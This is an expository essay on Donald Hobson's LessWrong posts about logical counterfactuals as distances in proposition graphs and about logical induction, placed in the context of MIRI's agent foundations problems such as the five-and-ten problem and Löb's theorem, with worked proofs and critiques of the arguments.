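# Donald Hobson's posts on decision theory, logical uncertainty and agent foundations

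## Background to 2019: the problems Hobson took up

Agent foundations is research on the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making. Its practitioners see it as groundwork for building AI that people can trust. The main center for this research in the 2010s was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which by its own account focused on such foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. Much of the discussion took place on the community blog LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Donald Hobson, a mathematician, has posted there on these questions since 2019.

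According to his LessWrong profile, Hobson has an MMath from Cambridge and went on to postgraduate study at Edinburgh. He has grouped some of his posts into three series, on logical counterfactuals, neural networks and assorted mathematics. Most of his other posts are short and stand alone. He published twenty posts between April 2022 and February 2025, none of which takes more than six minutes to read by the site's estimate. Five are questions to other readers, and the others are mostly small proposals, with a little pure mathematics and some commentary on other people's plans.

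### Agents inside the world they reason about

The problems behind Hobson's posts on decision theory and logic come largely from two MIRI documents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's technical agenda. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) covered much of the same ground under a single idea. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so other parts of that world can copy, predict or change it.

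An embedded agent is in a different position from someone playing a video game. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. The player chooses well by finding the input that gives the best output, arg max $f(a)$, and never has to include himself in his model of the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, works the same way. An embedded agent has no such function. It will take exactly one action, and which one it takes is a fact about its environment. It is also smaller than that environment, so it can't hold a full model of it.

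One problem is how an agent should choose when it faces a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent that plays a perfect copy of itself. The two will make the same move, so each gets either 3 or 1, and the agent does better by cooperating. Ordinary causal reasoning still recommends defecting, even to players who know that they share their source code. It holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, because neither player can physically affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accounts for the logical link between the two moves, but they admit that they can't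 say how far the link extends. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An LDT agent therefore cooperates with its copy. The best-known LDT is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees with it about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds a thousand dollars, and a predictor has put a million in the other only if it expected the player to leave the thousand. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it always yields a thousand dollars more than taking one, even though nearly all the people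 who take one box leave as millionaires and most of those who take both do not. Yudkowsky and Soares favor taking one box because they judge a pattern of behavior by how well it serves the agent.

To choose, an agent using logical decision theory (LDT) has to compare what follows if its procedure returns "cooperate" with what follows if it returns "defect". The procedure is deterministic, so one of these suppositions is mathematically impossible. A statement about what would follow if a logically false proposition were true is called a logical counterfactual. Defenders of LDT have to explain how to evaluate such statements, because an LDT agent can't choose without doing so.

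A related problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic settles as true or false but that the reasoner has not worked out. These include unproved conjectures and the output of any program that would take too long to run. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out, because that follows from the design. Real reasoners often know the design without having worked out the result.

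The usual proposal is to spread probability over "impossible possibilities", meaning consistent theories that each settle every sentence. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, leaves some sentences undecided, and no computable extension of it settles them all. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a theory that rich. A computable reasoner must therefore start with some wrong beliefs, and if it simply updates on each theorem as it finds a proof, its probabilities never converge. It also cannot avoid every Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, because an opponent who has worked out more consequences can always construct one. One response is to require protection only against bets that someone could compute quickly, which is part of the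 idea behind logical inductors, algorithms that price logical statements in a market.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's main illustration of the trouble with logical counterfactuals is almost insultingly simple. An agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code, $A()$, and that of its world, $U()$. The world's program returns 10 if $A()$ returns 10, and 5 if $A()$ returns 5. The agent spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

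$$[A()=5 \to U()=x] \;\wedge\; [A()=10 \to U()=y]$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five. If it finds none, it takes the ten.

That looks like a reasonable design. Given enough time to search, it takes the five.

The proof uses Löb's theorem. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". If a formal system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$:

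$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Then:

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. The agent's search reaches a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. The world's program then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. "If it takes the ten it gets 0" has a false antecedent, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
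4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the two programs, so the agent's own formal system can carry them out. It proves $\Box P \to P$.
5. By Löb's theorem it proves $P$. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

(Löb's theorem in this form is about proofs of any length, and the agent's search is finite. The papers on MIRI's *Research* page include a version for proofs of at most $n$ characters, which is the kind of result a bounded agent needs.)

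Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ spurious, but it contains no error. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten is worth nothing, which is true because the agent rejects the ten. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help.

Readers looked for flaws in the argument in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the LessWrong version of the chapter. Eigil Rischel asked why the same reasoning doesn't also prove that the agent takes the ten, which would make the whole system inconsistent. The answer reached in the exchange was that the program treats the two bills differently. The agent takes the five if it finds a certain proof, and takes the ten only if it fails to find one. Without assuming its own consistency, the system can't show in advance that the agent will fail. Abram Demski agreed in another thread that the bias comes from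 the code, and that the Löbian argument would favor the ten if the order of the checks were swapped.

Ian Televan objected, fairly it seems, that nobody had told this program to maximize anything, so taking the five was not a failure. Demski replied that a similar program had once been seriously proposed, and that a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write one again. That seems enough to make the example worth studying, though it makes this particular program less important than the question of what a good one would look like.

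The difficulty starts with material implication. In classical logic, "if $X$ then $Y$" is false only when $X$ is true and $Y$ is false. Once the agent takes the five, every sentence beginning "if the agent takes the ten" is therefore true, including both "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10". The second follows directly from the world's program. The agent can prove both, and its rule happens to make it act on the first.

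Assuming the false antecedent and reasoning from it works no better, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. This rule is called the principle of explosion, and its proof takes two steps. Suppose that the agent takes the ten, when its system already proves that it doesn't. From "it takes the ten", infer "it takes the ten or $B$", for any statement $B$. Since the agent does not take the ten, $B$ follows. A useful logical counterfactual would have to make "it would get 10" true and "it would get 0" false, but classical deduction from an impossible premise proves both.

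Using probabilities causes a different problem. An agent certain that it won't take the ten gives that action probability zero, so the probability of any result conditional on the action is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant think the obvious fix, making the agent slightly uncertain because it can't be sure its hardware will work, usually fails. An agent 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case where it does face it. Even when the conditional probabilities are defined, they may be absurd. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it is probably broken and can expect other things to go wrong too, but this is not a reason to prefer turning left.

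Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally and unpredictably works better in repeated games. But the agent still learns the wrong lesson when others respond to how it generally behaves. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a considered policy.

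Other repairs stay within logic. One is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action does something else. Scott Garrabrant noted in the comments that such an agent, given enough time, proves the correct payoff for each bill, but that the rule was designed for systems that contain every consequence of what they have proved. A real theorem prover might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five", and that could be enough to complete the Löbian loop. Demski preferred an agent that looks for the proof of the highest payoff and acts on it. This solves the five-and-ten problem because an agent that proved a falsely high payoff for an action would take that action and refute the claim, which can't happen if the system proves only truths. By his own account, it fails on a harder puzzle known as Troll Bridge.

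The simplest repair is to have the agent ignore its own source code and reason only about the outside world. Demski conceded that this works here. But an agent that ignores its own code can't use the fact that its opponent runs the same code, so it again defects against its copy. LDT needs an agent that knows its own code and can still reason sensibly about what would happen if it acted differently. In his 2019 sequence, Hobson tried to make this possible by measuring distances in a graph of propositions.

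### What the work was for

Demski and Garrabrant present the choice between two banknotes as a symptom of a more general problem. Even when everything about the world is known, nobody can formally define what it means for one action to have better consequences than another. MIRI did not expect future machines to fail at the banknote choice itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, and that people would need to understand what problem it was solving and why its methods should work. They drew a comparison with chess, for which Claude Shannon described an ideal solution using game trees and backtracking. No computer could carry out that solution in full, but practical chess programs needed its concepts. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that causal reasoning, despite its flaws, might be good enough to build a very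 capable system, so they did not expect ordinary AI research to produce the missing theory.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the defenses of this program and the replies to them. MIRI's staff most often defended it by appealing to "deconfusion", the claim that aligning AI is close to hopeless while people remain so confused about what agents and reasoning are. One of the main doubts is whether the results would ever apply to real systems. Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the idealized prediction method that AIXI is built on, are very similar to MIRI's work and do not seem to have been applicable to real AI. He suspected that axiomatic descriptions of good reasoning would be too demanding to use in any practical design.

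Dewey's doubt has proved right in one respect, since developers built today's systems by training large neural networks without waiting for a theory of counterfactuals. This doesn't show that the theory was unnecessary, because Soares and Fallenstein had feared much the same thing. By 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now says its focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and it does only a fairly small amount of alignment research.

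## 2019: logical counterfactuals as distances in a graph of propositions

In *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, a sequence of three posts from August and September 2019, Hobson approached logical counterfactuals by asking how far apart statements are instead of sorting them into true and false. If this worked, an agent that supposed something false, such as "I take the ten", would find "I get 10" nearby and "I get 0" far away. Hobson builds the graph of propositions and gives a test for when two graphs belong to the same theory, but he does not get as far as a counterfactual. The posts drew little response. LessWrong's *Counterfactuals* tag page shows 20 points for Part 1, 13 for Part 2 and 6 for Part 3, with no comments on any of them.

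### Proofs as paths

Hobson uses only two-way substitution rules, each of which lets a reasoner swap one expression for an equivalent one anywhere inside a larger expression. An ordinary rule of inference runs one way and may need several premises. Modus ponens, for example, takes "$p$" and "if $p$ then $q$" and yields "$q$". Part 1 gives such substitution rules for propositional logic, in which statements consist of letters such as $p$ and $q$, the constants $\top$ (true) and $\bot$ (false), and connectives such as "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$). Typical rules are $\alpha \wedge \beta \equiv \beta \wedge \alpha$ and $\alpha \wedge \alpha \equiv \alpha$, where the Greek letters stand for any expressions.

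The proposition graph has one node for each expression and an edge wherever a single rule turns one expression into another. A proof is then a path from $\top$ to the theorem, and Hobson compares the search for one to finding a path through an infinitely large maze. With the standard laws of propositional logic as rules, the theorem "if $p$ and $q$, then $p$" is six steps from $\top$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
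\top &\equiv \neg q \vee \top && \text{(anything "or true" is true)}\\
&\equiv \neg q \vee (\neg p \vee p) && \text{(excluded middle)}\\
&\equiv (\neg q \vee \neg p) \vee p && \text{(regrouping)}\\
&\equiv (\neg p \vee \neg q) \vee p && \text{(swapping)}\\
&\equiv \neg (p \wedge q) \vee p && \text{(De Morgan's law)}\\
&\equiv (p \wedge q) \to p && \text{(definition of "if")}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step introduces $\neg q$, but it could have introduced any other expression. $\top$ therefore has infinitely many neighbors, and most of them don't lead to anything useful.

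Modus ponens still works, but it takes a longer path through the graph. Suppose there are paths from $\top$ to $p$ and from $\top$ to $p \to q$. Following the first path backwards inside $p \to q$ turns it into $\top \to q$, which simplifies to $q$.

### Adding numbers and quantifiers

Part 2 extends the scheme to first-order theories, which can talk about objects such as numbers and use "for all". Hobson gives every expression a type. Statements have type $B$ and numbers have type $N$, and "less than" takes two numbers and returns a statement. With $S$ for "the next number after", the rules for "less than" include

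$$S\alpha < S\beta \equiv \alpha < \beta, \qquad \alpha < 0 \equiv \bot, \qquad 0 < S\alpha \equiv \top.$$

The statement $3 < 7$ is therefore four steps from $\top$. The first three steps each remove one successor from both sides, leaving $0 < 4$, and the fourth turns this into $\top$.

To let a reasoner replace a variable with a number, Hobson makes substitution a symbol, $\mathrm{Sub}$, with rules that push it inwards through an expression until it meets either the variable or a zero. Putting 5 for $X$ in $3 + X$ takes six steps: one to split the sum, one to turn $X$ into 5, three to move $\mathrm{Sub}$ past the successors in 3, and one to remove it at the 0. Hobson then adds four axioms for equality and "for all", each as a rule making the axiom equivalent to $\top$, and a rule that "for all $X$, $\top$" is equivalent to $\top$. This last rule allows generalization, because a reasoner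 who can get from $\top$ to $p$ without using any assumption about $X$ can take the same steps inside "for all $X$, $\top$" to reach "for all $X$, $p$".

Hobson says only that he believes these rules, "or something like it", produce predicate logic, and the printed version does not quite do so. Its axiom for replacing equals by equals begins "if $\alpha = \beta$", where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers unrelated to $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$, the variables being exchanged. If both numbers are 0, the condition holds, so whatever is true of one number is true of every number. Then $0 < 0$ is equivalent to $0 < 1$, and the theory is inconsistent. Changing the condition to "if $\Gamma = \Delta$" removes the problem.

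In the main theorem of Part 2, Hobson claims that a finite set of extra symbols and rules can reproduce any equivalence relation between expressions, provided that a computer could list its instances one by one and that it still holds when the same function is applied to both sides. He encodes expressions as strings of bits and has the substitution rules imitate a Turing machine. One rule turns an expression $\alpha$ into a starting tape that holds $\alpha$ and a guess $\beta$. The machine checks whether the two are equivalent and produces a "success" marker if they are, while a wrong guess leads to a dead end. After a success, the path runs the computation backwards to the starting tape, keeping the marker, and a final rule turns the marked tape into $\beta$. Hobson concludes that any proof system whose proofs a computer can check can become a graph of this kind.

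This is only an outline, as Hobson acknowledges, and it needs repairs. As stated, the theorem requires only that the desired equivalences hold, so the single rule $\alpha \equiv \beta$ would satisfy it by making everything equivalent. A useful version must also require that no other equivalences hold, which limits the choice of Turing machine. Hobson allows any machine, but the rules work in both directions, so if two runs ever reach the same tape, their inputs become equivalent. A machine that wiped its tape before accepting would make all expressions equivalent. The machine therefore has to keep its input on the tape throughout, and with that restriction the construction looks sound.

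### Joining a false statement to "true"

A connected component is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another. In a consistent theory, the component of $\top$ contains the theorems, and the component of $\bot$ contains the statements that the theory refutes. Each undecided statement is in another component, along with the statements provably equivalent to it.

The natural way to suppose that a refutable statement $e$ is true is to add the rule $e \equiv \top$. But a path already leads from $e$ to $\bot$, so the new rule joins the components of true and false, and everything else follows them in. Write $\sim$ for a chain of any number of steps. For any statement $B$,

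$$B \;\equiv\; B \wedge \top \;\equiv\; B \wedge e \;\sim\; B \wedge \bot \;\equiv\; \bot \;\sim\; e \;\equiv\; \top.$$

The steps before and after the middle chain use $P \wedge \top \equiv P$ and $P \wedge \bot \equiv \bot$, both listed among the basic equivalences on a University of Virginia course page. This is the principle of explosion again, expressed as a graph with one component.

Adding a single edge between $e$ and $\top$, without letting the rule apply inside larger expressions, does less damage because undecided statements stay in the same components. But the theorems and the refutable statements still merge into one component. For an agent that takes the five, "I get 10" and "I get 0" are both refutable, so connectedness can't distinguish them.

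Something like path length might separate the sensible consequences from the absurd ones. If $e$ is $L$ steps from $\bot$ in the original graph, the chain above has $2L + 4$ steps, so under the new rule every statement, however absurd, lies within $2L + 4$ steps of $\top$. If an agent can refute "I take the ten" in 20 steps, every statement is within 44 steps. Distance can pick out the sensible consequences only if they are closer than the absurd ones, and when the supposition is easily refuted, the distances can differ very little.

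Path length also depends on the choice of rules. Suppose a theorem is a million steps from $\top$. Adding a rule that links the two directly proves nothing new and changes no component, but it cuts the distance to one. Counterfactuals defined by raw distance would therefore vary with how someone happened to write down the axioms. Hobson tries to address this in Part 3.

### When two theories are the same

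Hobson wants a test for when two theories are "trivial distortions of each other". A theory here is a list of typed symbols and a list of substitution rules. A translation of theory $S$ into theory $T$, which Hobson calls a "transjection", replaces each symbol of $S$ with a fixed template built from the symbols of $T$. The translation is faithful, or a "projection" in his terms, if two expressions are connected in $S$ exactly when their translations are connected in $T$. He counts two theories as equivalent if each has a faithful translation into the other.

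His example uses two ways of writing the integers. $T_1$ has a constant 0 and two symbols, $a$ and $b$, which cancel in either order, so $a$ acts as "add one" and $b$ as "subtract one". Leaving out the brackets, $aaabb0$ and $baa0$ are connected because both come to 1. $T_2$ has a 0 and three symbols, with the rules

$$fffgg\,\alpha \equiv \alpha, \qquad f\alpha \equiv hg\,\alpha, \qquad fh\,\alpha \equiv hf\,\alpha, \qquad gh\,\alpha \equiv hg\,\alpha.$$

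$T_2$ looks nothing like $T_1$, but it also has one component for each integer. If $f$ counts as 2, $g$ as $-3$ and $h$ as 5, no rule changes the total, so $2\#f - 3\#g + 5\#h$ is the same throughout a component. Expressions with the same total are also in the same component. Replacing every $f$ with $hg$ and moving the $h$'s to the front turns any expression into $m$ copies of $h$ followed by $n$ copies of $g$, with total $5m - 3n$. Two such expressions have the same total only if they differ by some number of blocks of three $h$'s and five $g$'s. The rules can insert or remove $fffgg$, which becomes one of these blocks when each $f$ is replaced with $hg$.

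Hobson's translations send each symbol to a string with the same total. He checks the round trip for $a$ and leaves the others to the reader, but all five work:

| Symbol | Total | Translation | Translated back | Connected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | $ffg$ | $aaaabbb$ | $a$ |
| $b$ | −1 | $fg$ | $aabbb$ | $b$ |
| $f$ | 2 | $aa$ | $ffgffg$ | $f$ |
| $g$ | −3 | $bbb$ | $fgfgfg$ | $g$ |
| $h$ | 5 | $aaaaa$ | $ffgffgffgffgffg$ | $h$ |

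Hobson proves that two theories are equivalent whenever there are translations that undo each other in this way and that also respect the rules, meaning that the two sides of every rule in one theory have connected translations in the other. The argument is short. If each single step in $S$ becomes a path in $T$, then connected expressions have connected translations. For the converse, take two expressions whose translations are connected and translate them back. The results are connected too, and each is connected to the expression it came from. In the example, the rule that $ab$ cancels becomes a path of four steps in $T_2$:

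$$ffgfg \equiv ffghgg \equiv ffhggg \equiv fffgg \equiv \text{(nothing)}.$$

The test is useful because it is finite. One path for each symbol and each rule establishes something about infinitely many expressions.

The definition of equivalence is looser than the theorem, though, and probably looser than Hobson intended. It requires a faithful translation in each direction, but the two translations don't have to undo each other. Consider a theory with two independent pairs of cancelling symbols, $a$ with $A$ and $b$ with $B$, and another with three pairs, $x$ with $X$, $y$ with $Y$ and $z$ with $Z$. The smaller translates faithfully into the larger by using two of its three pairs. The larger translates faithfully into the smaller by sending $x$ to $aa$, $y$ to $b$ and $z$ to $abA$, with their partners going to the inverses. Standard results about free groups show that this second translation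 is faithful and that no pair of translations between the two theories undo each other. Hobson's definition still counts them as the same theory. Requiring translations that undo each other would rule this out and still count $T_1$ and $T_2$ as equivalent.

### What happens to the distances

Equivalence in this sense preserves which expressions are connected but not the distances between them, which the counterfactuals depend on. Cancelling $ab$ takes one step in $T_1$ and four by the path above in $T_2$. In the other direction, $fffgg$ cancels in one step in $T_2$, but its translation, six $a$'s followed by six $b$'s, takes six steps in $T_1$. The expressions $fh0$ and $hf0$ are one step apart in $T_2$ but have the same translation, so their distance in $T_1$ is zero.

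Translation can even change which of two statements is nearer. Before translation, $hff0$ is one step from $fffgghff0$, and $fffggffh0$ is two steps from it. After translation into $T_1$, $hff0$ is six steps away and $fffggffh0$ is zero steps away. If a counterfactual depended on which of two statements was nearer to the supposition, translating the theory could reverse the answer.

In the last lines of Part 3, Hobson proposes considering all the theories equivalent to a given one and weighting them by simplicity. He writes that "we can hope for" a less arbitrary kind of counterfactual this way, based on something like proof length but allowing statements to be partly true. He doesn't define simplicity or specify how to combine the distances from different theories.

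The results would depend almost entirely on the weighting. Adding a shortcut between two expressions that are already connected always gives an equivalent theory by Hobson's test. So for any refutable $e$ there is an equivalent theory in which $e$ is one step from $\bot$, and supposing $e$ true in that theory puts every statement within six steps of $\top$. A penalty for extra rules would make such theories count for less, which seems reasonable. But the weights would then depend on the language chosen to measure a theory's length. This moves some of the arbitrariness from the axioms to the measure of simplicity. It may do less harm there, but Hobson gives no argument that it would.

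Proof length itself is also open to doubt, and a better average over formalisms might not fix this. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is a reply to a similar conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. In its example, an agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2, which pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in PA that doing so pays 10. It finds none, so it takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively have paid 10.

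PA nevertheless proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Suppose that it takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
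5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove this, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent searches only for proofs up to length $n$, this argument still works, and its length grows only like $\log n$. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2, but every such proof is longer than $n$, so the wrong answer has by far the shorter proof. Path length in Hobson's graph is not exactly proof length, but he wanted something thematically similar, and this example counts more strongly against his proposal the more closely the two resemble each other.

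According to the post, the problem is that the reasoning in step 2 runs backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it. In a causal model, an intervention on an event cuts the event's links to its causes, so the change affects only what comes after. Hobson's graph has no "before" or "after" because every edge runs both ways.

### Bunthut's cut

Bunthut, another LessWrong user, later tried to supply the missing cut. Bunthut wanted to treat Hobson's graph like a causal graph, changing the supposed statement and recomputing what depends on it. This was meant to stop a reasoner from "outthinking the counterfactual", which means rederiving the truth by another route and reaching a contradiction.

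Changing one statement is not enough for this, since its double negation would let the reasoner carry out all the same proofs. Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of propositions at once. Let $e$ be a theorem, and let $C$ be a minimal set of propositions, not including $e$, such that every path from $\top$ to $e$ passes through $C$. Let $B$ be everything that a reasoner can prove without passing through $C$. The construction forbids the steps that lead from $B$ into $C$ or into the negations of its members, including the same steps inside larger expressions. For each member of $C$, it adds a rule making either that proposition or its negation equivalent to $\top$. When the altered graph has no path from $\top$ to $\bot$, a path from $\top$ to $e$ means that $e$ holds under the supposition, and a path from $\top$ to $\neg e$ means that $\neg e$ does.

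This gives a meaning to "if all these propositions had such-and-such truth values, would $e$ still hold?" But an agent wants to suppose only that it takes the ten, and turning that into a counterfactual requires choosing a barrier and which of its members to negate. Bunthut got stuck on this choice. A barrier may run close to $e$ or close to $\top$, and the definition favors neither. Bunthut thought that decision problems might narrow the choice, or that a single proposition might be too little information to fix an answer. The unfinished idea still offered a possible explanation of why logical inductors, when run only briefly, often give intuitive answers to counterfactual questions. If the supposition is closer to the conclusion than the axioms are, a short search finds the path from the supposition first. The barrier would prevent the search from ever finding the path from the axioms.

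In the comments, Darmani, who was working on counterfactuals in logics for programming languages, objected that Bunthut was getting stuck on superficial differences of formalism. Bunthut had adopted Hobson's rules partly because an inference with several premises is awkward to draw as an edge. Darmani pointed out that hypergraphs handle this easily, since one edge can join many nodes, and that the premises can also be combined into a single statement. Bunthut replied that the difficulty was the separation created by the barrier, not drawing the inferences. With single-premise rules, anything beyond the barrier comes only from propositions that have passed through it. A rule with two premises could combine one from beyond the barrier with one from $B$, and it was unclear whether the barrier would still separate them.

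Bunthut is right that the choice of rules matters, but Hobson's rules separate the two sides less completely than the reply suggests. From any statement $x$ beyond the barrier, one step leads to $x \wedge \top$. A reasoner can then expand the $\top$ into any theorem $b$ in $B$ whose proof avoids the forbidden steps, to get $x \wedge b$. Every step has a single premise, yet the result combines something from each side. The ban on the crossing steps is what protects the supposition, and a version with hypergraphs would need the same kind of ban.

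## 2020 to 2025: the limits of logical induction, and theorem provers as research tools

After 2019 Hobson moved from his own graph to logical inductors, the market-based algorithms that MIRI researchers had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. He posted an answer about them in 2020 and a list of questions in 2023. From 2023 he also suggested using theorem provers to do some of the research.

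### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language has a share that pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is 50 cents, the reasoner gives $\phi$ a probability of 50% that day and will buy or sell shares at that price.

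A theorem prover runs alongside the market. In the standard example, by day $n$ it has output every theorem with a PA proof of at most $n$ characters. The traders are programs that place orders each day based on past and present prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it follows from some assignment of true and false that fits the prover's output so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the time needed to compute the order for day $n$ grows no faster than some power of $n$.

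Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the prover reaches the theorem. After that, every share is certain to pay a dollar, so each day's purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents. A logical inductor therefore can't have these prices. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither one, ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost \$5 and are worth at least \$10.

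The algorithm has to find prices that survive the orders they provoke. This is possible because the paper requires every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm combines the traders into one, whose order for $\phi$ at prices $V$ is $T(V)[\phi]$. It then considers a map that moves each price by the size of the order and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\phi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

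Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At such a point the combined trader buys only shares that already cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit whichever sentences turn out true. The algorithm searches for an approximation to such a point that keeps the combined profit on day $n$ to at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the total never reaches a dollar. Before combining the traders, it scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget, because otherwise one trader's endless losses could offset another's endless gains.

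Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion. The prices converge, and the limits form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1, however long its proof is, so the market can price theorems accurately before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow to use. It has the first twelve of the seventeen properties that they list as desirable in a reasoner.

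### Checking one case after another

Eigil Rischel asked about the thirteenth in August 2020, in *How much is known about the "inference rules" of logical induction?*. People often become more confident in the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about every whole number, when they hear how many numbers it has been verified for. Rischel wanted to know which rules such updates follow, and proposed two. The first is that learning that $\phi(k)$ is true should not lower the probability of "for all $n$, $\phi(n)$". The second is that once a reasoner has verified every case up to $N$, the probability it gives the general claim should go to 1 as $N$ grows.

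The rule about single cases holds for the limiting prices, because they obey probability theory. The general claim implies each of its cases, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\forall n\,\phi(n) \mid \phi(k)) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\forall n\,\phi(n))}{\mathbb{P}(\phi(k))} \ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(\forall n\,\phi(n)).$$

Hobson answered that the rule about checking more and more cases fails, and that no method could satisfy it. His argument followed Gödel. Suppose some procedure correctly classified every statement of arithmetic as true or false. Arithmetic can describe the procedure, so it contains a sentence that amounts to "the procedure classifies this sentence as false", and the procedure would be wrong whether it classified that sentence as true or false.

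He later edited the answer to say that he had confused two concepts. The argument does rule out a method whose probabilities converge to the truth on every arithmetical statement, but Rischel had asked for something much weaker. A trivial method works for a general claim whose cases a computer can check. It assigns the claim probability $1 - 1/N$ after $N$ successful checks, and 0 as soon as one fails.

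Rischel's property still conflicts with other properties that a reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues call it Gaifman inductivity, after the logician Haim Gaifman, and note that no computable method can combine it with logically consistent beliefs in the limit. Gödel's reasoning does apply here, because one could use consistent probabilities that got every such claim right to construct a complete theory of a kind that a stronger version of the incompleteness theorem forbids. The trivial method avoids this problem only because its probabilities for different sentences don't have to be consistent with each other.

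Hobson also noted, as a drawback, that such a method must at times be nearly certain of something false. He argued for this using nonstandard models of arithmetic, but a simpler argument is enough. If the probability depends only on the cases checked and climbs to 1 for some true claim, it passes 99.9% after some number of cases $N$. Another claim could match the true one up to $N$ and fail at $N + 1$, and the method would give it the same probability after $N$ cases. This seems a weak objection to the rule, since a reasoner that was never nearly certain of a false generalization could never become nearly certain of a true one by checking cases.

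The rule fails for logical inductors, as a sentence about PA itself shows. Let $\phi(n)$ be "$n$ does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1". A computer can check any case, and if PA is consistent, every check succeeds and PA proves every case. But "for all $n$, $\phi(n)$" states that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA can't prove. By the paper's non-dogmatism theorem, any sentence the theory can't prove, including this one, has a limiting price below 1.

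The proof uses a trader that starts with a dollar and bets on the opposite, "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar in total. The prover never refutes the sentence, so each share might still pay \$1, and the trader would have exploited the market. The price must therefore converge to a value above zero. Conditioning the inductor on the cases that have passed doesn't help, because they are all theorems of PA already. The result is another logical inductor for PA, so the same theorem applies.

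For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day $n$ for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with $f(n)$ or fewer symbols" tends to 1, but its price for "PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length" does not.

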